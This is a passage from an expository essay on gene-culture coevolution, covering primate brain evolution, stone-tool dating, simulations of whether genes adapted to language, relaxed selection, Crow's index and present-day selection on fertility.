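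The children's brains were more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's, yet the children reasoned about objects no better. This would be expected if much of a human brain's value depends on what it learns from other people. However, the children had already spent two years among people who talked and pointed to them, so they may have learned some of their social skills. The experimenters were also human, and the apes might have done better with one of their own species. The results suggest that humans have an early advantage in learning from others, but not that this advantage is why the brain grew.

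### Diet and the energy budget

In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body weight. Group size and mating system did not predict brain size once the team controlled for body size and ancestry. Fruit provides more energy than leaves, and finding it may take a better memory.

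This result counts against the older social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates needed large brains to keep track of their companions. It is less of a problem for the cultural hypotheses, because foraging is one of the main things a young primate can learn from others. Muthukrishna and colleagues' model also predicts larger brains where knowledge gives access to more food. But DeCasien and colleagues show that diet may explain differences in brain size even if culture played no part.

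The results also depend on the measure of brain size and the dataset. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that diet consistently correlates with relative brain size, while sociality and cognition correlate with absolute size. Their own analysis suggests that a larger neocortex leads to larger groups. Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology*, got different results from different datasets, even for the same species. They doubt that such correlations can reveal what selection favoured.

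*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* more directly questions whether exchanging information would benefit primates enough to outweigh the disadvantages of living in groups and having a large brain. The paper adds that female baboons' foraging skill at about the age of weaning predicts their lifetime reproductive success, so the most important learning may happen too early for culture to contribute much. But an infant baboon spends that time beside its mother and could easily learn about foraging from her.

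Octopuses and their relatives show that culture isn't necessary for a large brain. The cephalopod study found that ecology explains differences in their brain size, while social life doesn't. This leaves open whether primate brains grew for a different reason.

In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner investigated causes by modelling energy use instead of comparing species. In their model, a female divides her energy between growing her brain, growing the rest of her body and reproducing, based on the measured energy needs of each kind of tissue. A larger brain lets her acquire more of the skills she needs to get energy. The model produced brains and bodies of human size when 60% of the challenges she faced were ecological, 30% were cooperative and 10% came from competition between groups. Cooperation favoured smaller brains, because partners could rely on each other's. Very large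 brains also required that extra skill keep helping her get more energy, without the gains soon levelling off. González-Forero and Gardner suggested that culture might have made this possible by supplying more to learn.

González-Forero's 2024 model reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven human and prehuman species without direct selection for larger brains. Selection favoured fertility, in the form of more ovarian follicles close to releasing an egg, and brains grew because development genetically linked brain size to the number of these follicles. This link arose only when people faced a difficult environment and, it seems, had cumulative culture. If the model is right, culture contributed to brain growth by changing how bodies develop rather than through selection for the cleverest learners. However, the model doesn't simulate people passing on skills, so the role of culture is an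 interpretation of its settings.

### Matching brains to tools

Archaeologists can partly check the loop by dating stone tools. The tool dates in the table come mainly from Key (2026), *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. The brain volumes are rough because few skulls survive from most periods.

| Years ago | Tools and techniques | Typical brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools | 400–500 |
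| 1.75 million | First hand axes | 600–900 |
| 600,000 | Toolmaking becomes much more complex | 1,000–1,250 |
| 300,000 | Flakes struck from carefully prepared cores | 1,300–1,450 |
| Last 50,000 | Cave art, farming, writing, machines | 1,300–1,500 |

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the distinct steps needed to make each kind of tool. The tools they used for comparison, made by chimpanzees, by inexperienced people and by random flaking, took one to six steps. Tools from before 1.8 million years ago stayed within that range. Tools made between then and 600,000 years ago took four to seven steps, and later tools took five to 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a similar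 but looser date, and adds that fixing a stone point to a shaft is very hard to learn just by watching.

By the rough figures in the table, 60–90% of the growth in brain size had happened by then. Judging by stone tools, cumulative culture therefore came too late to have driven most of that growth.

Defenders of the loop reply that people may have accumulated knowledge about plants, animals or woodworking that left no trace, since wood rarely survives. They add that even traditions simple enough for each generation to reinvent could have favoured better learners. In Key's account of how this might have worked, cutting tools gave access to meat and marrow, better food allowed a smaller gut, and the energy saved could feed a larger brain capable of more complex foraging. Cooking might have had a similar effect, if people were cooking that early. The smaller gut of *Homo erectus* fits this explanation,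 but a change in climate or diet could have started the same process with little help from culture.

There is also some evidence that selection could have acted on toolmaking ability. Key cites experiments by Erin Hecht and colleagues in which people with stronger connections beneath one part of the frontal lobe made better hand axes. But training also changed brain structure, so some of what looks like inherited talent may come from practice.

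Changes in tools and brains match best after 600,000 years ago. Toolmaking became more complex, and Key notes that brains changed in both size and organisation during the later part of this period. Neanderthals and modern humans also evolved very large brains on separate branches. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), cumulative culture may have begun before the two lines split, in which case both could have inherited the start of the loop. But the dates are too imprecise to show whether tools or brains changed first, and Key also warns that the order is unclear.

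Culture didn't enlarge the brain in every human species. *Homo floresiensis*, a small species on the Indonesian island of Flores, was still making stone tools less than 100,000 years ago with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's.

### Growing knowledge without growing brains

Brains had reached roughly their present size by 300,000 years ago, but most of the technology in the archaeological record is much more recent. Larger brains therefore don't explain how people went from stone points to aircraft. The argument between Soares and Pope is largely about this later period.

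The brain's shape did change. In 2018, Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported that the skulls of early *Homo sapiens* were longer and lower than ours, and that the modern rounded shape emerged gradually, becoming typical between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. That period overlaps with the spread of art and ornaments, so some genetic change in the brain may have contributed to that spread, though nobody knows whether a rounder brain works better.

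Bentley and O'Brien describe research that instead credits larger populations, which produce more inventions and give good ideas more chances to spread before they are lost. Muthukrishna and colleagues similarly suggest that once the difficulty of childbirth stopped brains from getting larger, people could accumulate more knowledge by dividing it among specialists and spending longer in education. On this view, the additional knowledge was stored through culture, and the part of the feedback loop that enlarged the brain stopped.

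Human brains may even have shrunk about 3,000 years ago, according to a 2021 analysis of nearly 1,000 skulls by Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues. They compared people to ants and proposed that living in complex societies and sharing knowledge, including through writing, reduced each person's need for a large brain.

Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline. More than half of the skulls came from the last 100 years, and only 23 dated from between 3,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that mattered most. Complex societies also arose at different times in different places, so a single date for the whole world made little sense. DeSilva's team replied in 2023 that brains have shrunk, though the timing and cause are still unsettled.

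Brains plausibly shrank somewhat over the last 10,000–20,000 years, but bodies also became smaller, which may account for much of the change. Muthukrishna and colleagues wonder whether the shrinkage resembles the temporary decline in their simulation. But that decline happened when copiers first replaced individuals who learned alone, and by 20,000 years ago people had been copying one another for hundreds of thousands of years. Ancient DNA does not clearly support a genetic decline either, since the polygenic score for brain volume showed no significant trend in western Eurasia. Neither side of the debate over shrinkage finds the growth that the loop would predict in the period when people had by far the most to learn.

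## Whether language changed too fast for genes to track it

People may already have been talking when human brains reached their present size, about 300,000 years ago. If genes adapted to language, then culture shaped the evolution of a trait that most other human abilities depend on. But languages change quickly. English, Russian and Hindi all descend from a language that people spoke less than 10,000 years ago. By comparison, an allele with the median advantage in the ancient-DNA scan by Akbari and colleagues takes about 30,000 years to rise from a frequency of 1% to 50%.

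### Did the brain adapt to language, or language to the brain?

Since the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that children learn grammar too easily, from too little evidence, to be starting from nothing. He proposed that they inherit Universal Grammar, a set of principles that hold in every language. Many of these principles seem arbitrary. For example, "he" can mean John in "John said he won" but not in "He said John won", though a different rule would apparently have worked just as well.

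Chomsky doubted that natural selection explained this inheritance. In 1990, Pinker and the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that it must, because language, like the eye, has many parts that work together and would hardly arise by chance. They compared the arbitrary rules to modem settings, which don't matter as long as both computers use the same ones. A child already inclined towards the local settings would learn to communicate sooner, and might leave more descendants.

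Over many generations, inherited bias could then replace learning, a process called genetic assimilation. The usual explanation is the Baldwin effect, in which selection favours individuals who need less and less experience to develop a useful trait. Ostriches, for instance, have calluses where their bodies touch the ground when they sit. Their ancestors may have got these from rubbing, and selection may then have favoured birds whose skin thickened sooner, until chicks grew calluses inside the egg.

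The anthropologist Terrence Deacon argued in 1997 that language and the brain had coevolved. Languages adapted to what children could learn, while the demands of using symbols selected for brains that could meet them. Christiansen and Chater (2008), in *Language as shaped by the brain*, argue that language did most of the adapting. Each generation keeps forms that are easy to learn and use, and loses others, so languages come to fit brains that evolved largely for other purposes. For example, English speakers tend to put long phrases after short ones and Japanese speakers do the reverse, and in both languages the preferred order puts less strain on memory.

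### The moving-target argument

An inherited bias helps a child learn a language only while the language fits it. An allele that inclines children to expect verbs before objects, for example, would slow their learning if the language later put objects first. When such changes come faster than selection can spread alleles, children with no bias either way do best. *The language faculty that wasn't* contrasts this with vision, which had tens of millions of years to adapt to a fairly stable visual world.

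Migration makes the problem worse because languages diverge once groups separate, and genes that tracked those languages would diverge too. Yet Aboriginal Australian children readily learn English, although their ancestors separated from those of Europeans at least 40,000 years ago. Christiansen and Chater also ask why genes would have adapted only to abstract principles and not to the clicks, tones or word order of the language people spoke.

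One reply is that universal principles of language don't change, so genes could adapt to them. Christiansen and Chater call this circular because, if genes made the principles universal, the principles couldn't have been universal before those genes spread. Their objection seems right for arbitrary rules, but some features might be universal for practical reasons, and those could have been universal before any genes adapted to them.

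### Simulating genes and a language together

*Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution* (Chater, Reali and Christiansen, 2009) tested the argument with simulations, and *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity* (Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues, 2012) describes a later version. In the later simulation, 100 people speak a language with 20 features, each of which can be plus or minus. Each person has one gene per feature, and its allele can be biased towards plus, biased towards minus, or neutral. Children guess each feature until they get it right. With a biased allele they guess the favoured value 95% of the time, and with a neutral one they guess each value half the time.

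| Child's allele | Average guesses if the language fits the bias | Average guesses if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 1.05 | 20 |
| Neutral | 2 | 2 |

Only the half of the population that learns the whole language fastest has children. A child gets each gene from one parent at random, and each gene has a 1% chance of mutating. Each feature of the language has a fixed chance of changing every generation.

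If the language never changes, biased alleles that match it take over. Christiansen, Reali and Chater describe an earlier version of the model in *The Baldwin Effect Works for Functional, but Not Arbitrary, Features of Language*. In that version, the takeover took 51 generations under the standard settings and between 23 and 1,045 under others. The next table combines results from several versions in which the language changes.

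| Chance that a feature changes, per generation | Average time between changes, at 28 years per generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28,000 years | Genes adapt to the language |
| 1% | 2,800 years | Neutral alleles gain some advantage |
| 10% | 280 years | Neutral alleles predominate |

Selection in the model is so strong that 51 generations, or about 1,400 years, are enough for assimilation. A language feature would have to stay the same for much longer than that for real genes to assimilate it.

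Slow language change is also a problem for Pinker and Bloom, because Universal Grammar requires specialised biases that everyone shares. When Baronchelli and colleagues split a simulated population in two and let language change slowly, the groups' languages drifted apart and their genes followed, so each group evolved inborn biases towards its own language. When language changed fast, the groups stayed genetically similar, but their alleles were mostly neutral rather than specialised.

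Perhaps language changed slowly at first, as stone tools did, and genes adapted before it sped up. Baronchelli and colleagues tested this in a model by steadily raising the rate of language change from zero to 10% over 2,000 generations. Biased alleles spread early on, but neutral ones replaced them as the language changed faster. This result is less convincing than the others because the model's high mutation rate keeps supplying new neutral alleles. A real population might take far longer to lose a bias that everyone had.

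Speakers' biases might also influence how a language changes. Christiansen and colleagues found that genes could then track a language that was also changing at random, but only if the genes determined at least half the direction of change. Even then, assimilation took 835 generations. Christiansen and Chater conclude that arbitrary features of language would have to be strongly inborn from the start, which leaves little for the Baldwin effect to explain.

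### Objections to the simulations

A biased child saves about one guess when the language fits the bias and wastes 18 when it doesn't, so on average the bias helps only if the language fits it more than 95% of the time. These numbers depend on the assumption that children learn by repeated guessing, which is hardly how real children learn.

De Boer and Thompson (2018), in *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations*, set the gain and the loss equal and calculated the chance that a bias carried by one person would eventually spread to everyone. In a population of 500, with a feature that changed about every ten generations, this chance was about a third of what it would be without cultural change. With 15,000 people and a change every two generations, it was about a tenth. A bias was more likely to spread if a few biased speakers could shift the language towards the form they preferred.

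Hunter-gatherer language groups average only about 1,500 people, few enough for genetic drift to help spread a bias. De Boer and Thompson therefore call rapid cultural change an obstacle to genetic specialisation, not a roadblock. But specialisation for a whole set of arbitrary rules would require many biases to spread, each an unlikely event. Different groups would probably also have acquired different rules, unless these biases all spread in one population before people dispersed.

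*An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* reports further objections by Szabolcs Számadó and colleagues. They point out that selection can act quickly when a population is genetically varied, and that the immune system copes with fast-changing microbes. Christiansen and Chater had already discussed the immune system. It can add new antibodies without giving up old ones, whereas a bias towards one word order is a bias against the others.

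### Why culture may favour weak biases

Even when a language is stable, selection may not produce strong inborn constraints. Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016), in *Culture Shapes the Evolution of Cognition*, modelled learners who have to work out which of two languages the people around them speak. Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, explains the model step by step. Each learner has, say, 100 genes, and the share of them that favour language A sets the strength of the learner's bias. Learners combine this bias with the speech they hear by Bayes' rule:

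odds of A after listening = odds of A before listening × (probability of the speech if the language is A ÷ its probability if the language is B)

They then choose the more probable language. People who share a language with more of the population have more children.

A strong bias leads to a different choice than a weak one only when the evidence points the other way. Suppose one learner starts out 51% sure that the language is A, and another 99% sure. If the speech they hear fits A and B equally well, both choose A. If the speech is ten times more probable under B, the first learner switches to B, but the second, whose starting odds were 99 to 1, still chooses A.

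In a population with a slight average bias towards language A over language B, people who hear ambiguous speech tend to choose A, and A soon becomes the common language. Selection then favours a slight bias towards A. But once nearly everyone speaks A, children hardly ever hear speech that points to B, so those with a strong bias do no better than those with a weak one. Mutation can then weaken strong biases.

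*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* runs its model from two opposite starting points. In one, every learner can acquire only one type of language, and in the other, learners have no preference. Both populations end up with a very weak bias and with almost everyone speaking the same type of language. A feature found in nearly every language is therefore poor evidence of a strong inborn rule. Thompson and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume weak biases by default wherever culture is involved.

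The result depends partly on learners always choosing the more probable language. If they chose at random in proportion to the odds, a learner who was 51% sure of language A after hearing ambiguous speech would pick it only 51% of the time, and a stronger bias would matter more. The model also leaves out rapid change imposed from outside. Still, it gives genes a larger role than Chater, Reali and Christiansen do. They conclude that the genetic basis of language did not coevolve with language, whereas in this model genes respond to language quickly, though the response stays small.

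### *FOXP2*, *NOVA1* and the age of language

In 2001, geneticists traced a speech disorder in a British family to a single changed DNA letter in the gene *FOXP2*. The disorder affected half the relatives across three generations and mainly disrupts the sequences of mouth and face movements needed for speech. The human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee version at two positions. In 2002, Wolfgang Enard and colleagues inferred from the DNA around the gene that a selective sweep had spread these changes within the last 200,000 years. That date seemed to fit a recent origin of language.

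Neanderthals and Denisovans also had both changes to the FOXP2 gene. Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025), in *What enables human language?*, date the changes to between 6 million and 600,000 years ago. In 2018, Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined a larger and more diverse set of genomes and found no evidence of a recent sweep. The earlier sign of one seems to have come from the mix of people in the original small sample. Selection may still have favoured the two changes, but too long ago to leave a clear trace.

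*FOXP2* is not a gene for grammar. Fish and reptiles have versions of it, and young zebra finches copy songs less well when researchers reduce its activity in one part of the brain. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* reports no link between 13 common variants and language ability in 812 people, though a sample of that size could easily miss small effects.

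A change in *NOVA1*, another gene active in the brain, is more recent. Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, found the modern version in all but six of 650,058 human sequences, while Neanderthals and Denisovans had the older one. They estimate a selection coefficient of 0.082% (p = 0.019). If this coefficient is the advantage per copy, the modern version would have taken about 157,000 years to go from 1% to 50%. Because they tried several tests for a sweep, they call the result of another one only suggestive.

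The team also gave mice the human version. The protein bound to RNA much as before, but cells processed some RNA differently, including RNA from genes involved in vocalisation. Both pups and adults made different calls. This is good evidence that the change can affect vocal behaviour. But mice learn very little of their vocal repertoire, so the experiment can't show that the change helped people to speak, or that it spread for that reason.

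Another approach is to date the capacity for language as a whole. All living populations have language, so their common ancestors probably had the capacity for it before they began to separate. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, date that separation to 135,000 years ago, which gives a minimum age for the capacity. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that it is about half a million years old, because they think Neanderthals had something like modern speech.

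Even the later date leaves about 4,800 generations, enough for an allele with a 0.1% advantage to rise in frequency from 1% to 50%. If genes had adapted to particular languages over that time, children should find their ancestors' languages easier to learn than others, but according to Baronchelli and colleagues, they don't.

### What genes could follow

Genes might still have adapted to the features that changing languages share. Indigo buntings have adapted to a changing environment in this way. They navigate by the stars, and the constellations shift over evolutionary time, but the birds inherit a tendency to find the point around which the sky turns rather than a map of the stars. Young buntings raised in a planetarium whose sky turned around Betelgeuse treated that star as north.

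Vowels may be a similar case. In a model by Bart de Boer that Smith describes, speakers keep their vowels as far apart as their mouths and ears allow, so that listeners can distinguish them. People who can produce or hear a wider range communicate better and have more children. As these people become more common, the vowels spread further apart, which favours people with a still wider range. In this model, genes and culture each cause changes in the other even if no particular vowel lasts.

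Christiansen and colleagues found that alleles could also become fixed when they improved communication itself. In their simulation, this took 33 to 269 generations, even when everyone started with neutral alleles and learning was noisy. They suggest that the ability to learn a large vocabulary evolved this way.

| Part of language | How stable is it? | Could genes have tracked it? |
|---|---|---|
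| Particular words, sounds and word orders | Often changes within a few thousand years | Very unlikely |
| Arbitrary rules of grammar | Nothing practical keeps them the same | Probably no more than weak biases |
| Building messages from reusable parts | Useful in every language | Yes, but culture can also produce it |
| Vocal control, hearing and memory for words | Useful in every language | Yes |

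Nicaraguan Sign Language shows how much structure a language can develop without genetic change. It began in the 1980s, when deaf people who had each invented their own gestures at home came together. Arnon and colleagues describe how the first signers typically showed a ball bouncing down a hill with a single movement. Later cohorts used separate signs for the bouncing and the descent, which they could combine with other signs. This change took decades, far too little time for natural selection to have caused it.

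But those signers already had modern human brains. De Ruiter and Levinson (2008) object in *A biological infrastructure for communication underlies the cultural evolution of languages* that if languages simply adapted to a large primate brain, it is hard to see why other primates don't have them. Arnon and colleagues answer that language depends on several abilities with separate histories, including vocal learning and a strong urge to share information, and that no single mutation produced it.

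Experiments with captive baboons suggest that motivation may be an important part of the difference. Baboons don't normally pass on communication systems by copying one another. But when researchers rewarded them for reproducing visual patterns, and had each baboon copy the patterns the previous one had produced, the patterns became more systematic as they were passed on. Human children don't need such rewards, so some of the genes that evolved in response to language may affect how much people want to copy and communicate.

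## Where culture weakens selection, and where selection continues

Dairying, starchy food and perhaps language changed human genes by making certain alleles more useful. Other parts of culture make differences in people's alleles matter less. Someone with poor eyesight can wear glasses, and someone with weak jaws can eat cooked food. Biologists call this buffering, and it leads to relaxed selection, in which alleles that once reduced people's chances of having children do so less or not at all. This was the core of Wallace's claim that the mind had freed the body from natural selection.

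### How buffering works

Harmful alleles never disappear completely, because mutation keeps producing them. Their frequency settles where new copies arise as fast as selection removes old ones, at roughly:

p = u / s

Here *u* is the chance per generation that a normal copy mutates into a harmful one, and *s* is the disadvantage of carrying it. If *u* is 1 in 100,000 and *s* is 1%, the harmful copy's frequency settles at 0.1%. If a treatment then removes nine-tenths of the harm, the frequency eventually rises to 1%, but getting halfway there takes about 700 generations, or nearly 20,000 years, by the formulas used in *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism* (Lynch 2016). Even a medicine that transforms patients' lives within a decade can therefore have almost no effect on allele frequencies for thousands of years.

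Traits that depend on many genes can respond sooner. Caesarean sections save women whose babies are too large for the birth canal, and so weaken selection against that mismatch. In 2016, Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues used a model to calculate that the operation had already made the mismatch 10–20% more common. Nobody has confirmed this figure by measuring mothers and babies over several generations.

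Cultural buffering also slows the spread of useful alleles, as fermented milk seems to have done with lactase persistence in Central Asia. Kasser and colleagues add that drift has more influence on an allele once culture shields it from selection.

Their main example is skin colour. Light skin helps the body make vitamin D, but dark pigment protects folate, a vitamin that strong sunlight breaks down. Culture could weaken selection for both light and dark skin. Clothes block the sun, and early people may have used ochre, a clay pigment, as a sunscreen. Fatty fish supplies vitamin D, which might explain why the Inuit tan strongly although they live far north.

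This is still a hypothesis. If fish weakened selection for light skin, peoples with a long history of eating it might have more variation in their pigmentation genes, and ancient DNA might show selection weakening when the diet changed. Kasser and colleagues present these as open questions. They also warn that DNA from living people may look much the same whether culture shielded an allele from selection or the allele was never under selection.

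Buffering slows genetic change, whereas a practice that creates new selection speeds it up, as farming may have done by favouring light skin. One practice can have both effects. Clothes reduce the need for dark skin, but they also reduce how much vitamin D the body makes, which could favour lighter skin in places with little sun.

Medicine can also create selection. Lynch imagines a mutation with a 1% disadvantage and supposes that doctors screen a fifth of the population for it and prevent carriers they find from passing it on. Selection against the mutation rises to about 21%, and its frequency falls toward a much lower level, getting halfway there in about three generations.

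### Crow's index

If medicine keeps nearly every child alive, selection can still act through differences in how many children people have. The geneticist James Crow devised a way to compare the two routes. Crow (1958), in *Some Possibilities for Measuring Selection Intensities in Man*, divides the variance in the number of children by the square of the average, counting everyone from birth. People who die young count as having no children. The resulting index, I, has two parts:

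I = I_m + I_f / p_s

The mortality part, I_m, is the share of people who die before adulthood divided by p_s, the share who survive. I_f is the variance in the number of children among survivors, divided by the square of the mean number.

Suppose half of all girls die young and every survivor has four children. The average is two children per girl born and the variance is 4, so I is 4/2², or 1, all of it due to deaths. If half the survivors instead have two children and half have six, I_f is 4/16, or 0.25, and I rises to 1 + 0.25/0.5, or 1.5. If only 2% of girls die young and survivors' family sizes vary in the same way, I falls to about 0.28, and deaths account for only 7% of it.

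Crow applied the formula to American women who were 45–49 at the 1950 census. The table shows his results for three levels of mortality, and the last row gives the formula's result for a death rate of 2%.

| Share who die before or during their childbearing years | I_m | I_f / p_s | I | Share of I from deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.29 | 3.29 | 30% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 1.63 | 2.06 | 21% |
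| 10% | 0.11 | 1.27 | 1.38 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.02 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 2% |

Smaller families don't necessarily reduce the index. The average number of children fell from 3.9 among women counted in 1910 to 2.3 among those counted in 1950, but I_f rose from 0.78 to 1.14 because births had become more unequal relative to the average. Calculated with the death rates each group had lived through, the whole index fell by only about 20%, from 2.57 to 2.06. Jones's argument that evolution is over because nearly all babies survive therefore depends heavily on his other claim, that family sizes vary little.

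Marriage customs also affect the index. *Demographic Sources of Variation in Fitness* (van Daalen and Caswell, 2024) describes a study of nineteenth-century Utah in which the index for men was about 1.1 in 1830 and fell by almost half as monogamy replaced polygamy. The index for women stayed at around 0.5–0.6.

### A ceiling on selection

Crow's index is an upper limit on how fast selection could change a population. It gives the proportional rise in average fitness per generation if children inherited their parents' fitness exactly. Actual inheritance is not exact. Some people have no children for reasons that may have nothing to do with their alleles, such as never meeting the right partner or dying in a war.

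Van Daalen and Caswell calculated how large the index would be if luck were the only cause of differences. They gave all women of the same age in a population the same chance of dying and of having a baby. In 1950, for example, a 26-year-old Japanese woman had about a 25% chance of giving birth that year. Women with identical chances still end up with different numbers of children.

| Population of women | Index from luck alone | Index measured from family records |
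|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1891 | 0.62 | – |
| Sweden, 2010 | 0.46 | – |
| Finland, late 1700s to mid-1800s | 1.15 | 2.03 |

Luck could therefore explain 57% of the Finnish figure. The rest might reflect genes, but might equally reflect wealth, marriage or where people lived. Across 18 other populations, the median index for women was only 0.34, within the range that luck could produce. However, such studies often leave out childless people and so underestimate the variation.

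Van Daalen and Caswell (2017) report in *Lifetime reproductive output* that as people in 40 developed countries lived longer, the share of the variance in number of children due to chance in births, rather than in survival, rose from about 50% to about 99%.

*Cancer incidence increasing globally* uses only the mortality part of the index, partly because birth control is so common. That makes sense for a study of deaths, but it would be misleading as a measure of all selection. Families still differ in size when people use contraception, but the differences depend more on whether people want children and less on how easily they conceive.

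### Forecasts of genetic decline

Some geneticists fear that relaxed selection will slowly damage human health. Maxwell's *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics* recounts how Hermann Muller explained the problem in 1950 by comparing harmful mutations to delivery trucks. A company that buys two trucks a year and keeps each for three years will have a fleet of six. If it keeps them longer, the fleet grows. Similarly, more harmful mutations accumulate in a population if selection takes longer to remove each one.

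A newborn has about 100 new mutations, and Lynch assumes that at least one of them reduces fitness by about 1%. Selection takes roughly 100 generations to remove such a mutation, so by Muller's reasoning the average person carries about 100 of them. If selection stopped entirely, each generation the average would rise by one and fitness without medical help would fall by about 1%. Lynch says this decline could be as large as 5%. He expects noticeable changes within about a century in countries with widespread medical care, perhaps especially in the brain, because so many genes affect it.

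His assumption about the number of harmful mutations is not extreme. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* gives a conservative estimate of about two new ones per person. It is harder to determine how these mutations affect people who have access to medicine.

Maxwell argues that Lynch confuses two environments, one with modern medicine and one without. Type 1 diabetes was once fatal in childhood, but people with insulin can now live long lives and have families. An allele that raises the risk of diabetes may spread because it no longer reduces fitness much, so its spread can't be reducing fitness by the old amount. People would suffer the predicted 1% loss of fitness if they went back to living without modern medicine. The prediction doesn't mean that they will run 1% slower or score 1% lower on intelligence tests.

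Lynch also cites an experiment with mice that had faulty DNA repair and a mutation rate 6.7 times the human one. Offspring per mating fell by 3.35% per generation, which he scales down to 0.5% for humans. Maxwell objects that the experiment raised the mutation rate instead of relaxing selection. The researchers also mated brothers with sisters, which exposes the effects of recessive mutations that would mostly stay hidden in a large human population.

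Maxwell is right that fitness need not fall while treatment works. But a population in which more people need insulin or surgery would have higher medical costs and would suffer more if supplies failed, and Lynch is right to count illness as a harm even when it doesn't affect the number of children. A buffered mutation starts becoming more common at once, so Maxwell's point that it needs 700 generations to get halfway to its new frequency is only partly reassuring. Still, by Lynch's own figures, four generations without selection would raise the average number of harmful mutations only from about 100 to 104, which doctors would struggle to detect amid changes in diet, pollution and diagnosis.

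Selection against new mutations has also continued. Older fathers pass on more mutations, because the cells that produce sperm keep dividing and copying their DNA. In 2017, Ruben Arslan and colleagues found that in four Western populations, one of them from the twentieth century, people with older fathers were less likely to survive and had fewer children. Woodley of Menie, Sarraf and Fernandes (2018), in *Mutation accumulation is still potentially problematic, despite declining paternal age*, countered that this selection might be too weak to prevent mutations from accumulating. In their reply, *Relaxed selection and mutation accumulation are best studied empirically*, Arslan and colleagues said that most warnings about accumulation came from editorials with rough calculations. These tend to leave out the decline of marriage between relatives and selection before birth, which removes some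 harmful mutations through miscarriage. They knew of no study that had tested whether harmful mutations were becoming more common from one birth cohort to the next.

The forecasts also have an ugly history. Muller thought harsh natural selection would return unless people deliberately controlled who reproduced. Lynch makes no such proposal, but Roth and Wakeley, in *Taking Exception to Human Eugenics*, criticised him for reopening the subject of eugenics without clearly presenting it as a warning. Even if Lynch's numbers are correct, they don't justify controlling anyone's reproduction.

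### Selection on family size today

Researchers can measure present-day selection by testing whether people with certain alleles have more children. In a 2017 study of Icelanders, Augustine Kong and colleagues used a polygenic score for years of schooling. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, and the pattern was stronger among women. The link remained among people with the same amount of schooling, so time spent in education doesn't fully explain it. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, or 0.028 per generation.

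The recent Icelandic decline is fast by evolutionary standards. It is about 16 times as fast as the rise in the schooling score in ancient western Eurasia, which was less than 0.002 standard deviations per generation, although the two studies used different scores. At the Icelandic rate, selection would undo the whole ancient rise in just over 600 years.

The effect on actual schooling is still tiny. The score explained about 4% of the variation in schooling, so if the standard deviation of schooling is three years, a fall of 0.028 in the score predicts a loss of about six days per generation. Kong and colleagues thought the full genetic component might be falling two to three times as fast as the score. If it falls three times as fast and accounts for 30% of the variation, the predicted loss is about seven weeks per generation.

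Jonathan Beauchamp's 2016 estimate for Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953 was similar, at about six weeks of schooling per generation. Average schooling rose by years over the twentieth century, so cultural change easily outweighed selection.

In 2022, David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui tested whether 33 polygenic scores predicted how many children people had, using data from 409,629 people in UK Biobank. Scores that predict higher earnings, more education and better health tended to predict fewer children. The pattern was strongest among poorer people and those who became parents young, and it reversed among older parents. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui suggest that people who could earn more have fewer children because they give up more income when they stop work to raise them. If so, the labour market is creating this selection, and a change in childcare or parental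 leave could weaken it. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better educated than the general population, which may distort the size of these effects.

Selection also affects the body. In 2010, Sean Byars and colleagues studied women in Framingham, Massachusetts, and projected that after ten generations of current selection, women there would be about 2 cm shorter and 1 kg heavier, have their first child five months earlier and reach menopause ten months later. The projection assumes that selection stays the same for nearly 300 years, which is unlikely when family life changes so quickly.

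On Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, the average age at which women had their first child fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues used family trees to separate genetic from other influences, and concluded in 2011 that part of the change was a genetic response to selection. But families may also have passed on ideas about when to marry.

### Could selection reverse low birth rates?

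No matter how small-family norms spread, people who have large families despite them contribute more to the next generation. If alleles influence how many children people have, selection should gradually raise the birth rate. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that population forecasters should allow for this, because forecasters generally assume that fertility in rich countries will settle at a low level.

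Crow's index can be used to estimate how fast fertility could recover. If nearly everyone survives to adulthood, average fertility rises each generation by a proportion equal to the index multiplied by the heritability of family size. Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015 that common genetic variants account for about 10% of the variation in women's number of children. With that heritability and an index of 0.6, fertility would rise by 6% per generation. A population averaging 1.6 children per woman would reach 2.1, about enough to replace itself, in five generations, or 140 years.

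This calculation assumes that the same alleles keep increasing fertility, which is doubtful. In 2017, Tropf and colleagues compared genetic influences across seven populations and different periods, and concluded that up to 75% of the genetic influence on number of children within a single population was not shared across populations and periods. An allele that leads to more children where people marry young may do nothing where most women use contraception and have careers. If the relevant alleles change every generation or two, selection can't have much cumulative effect.

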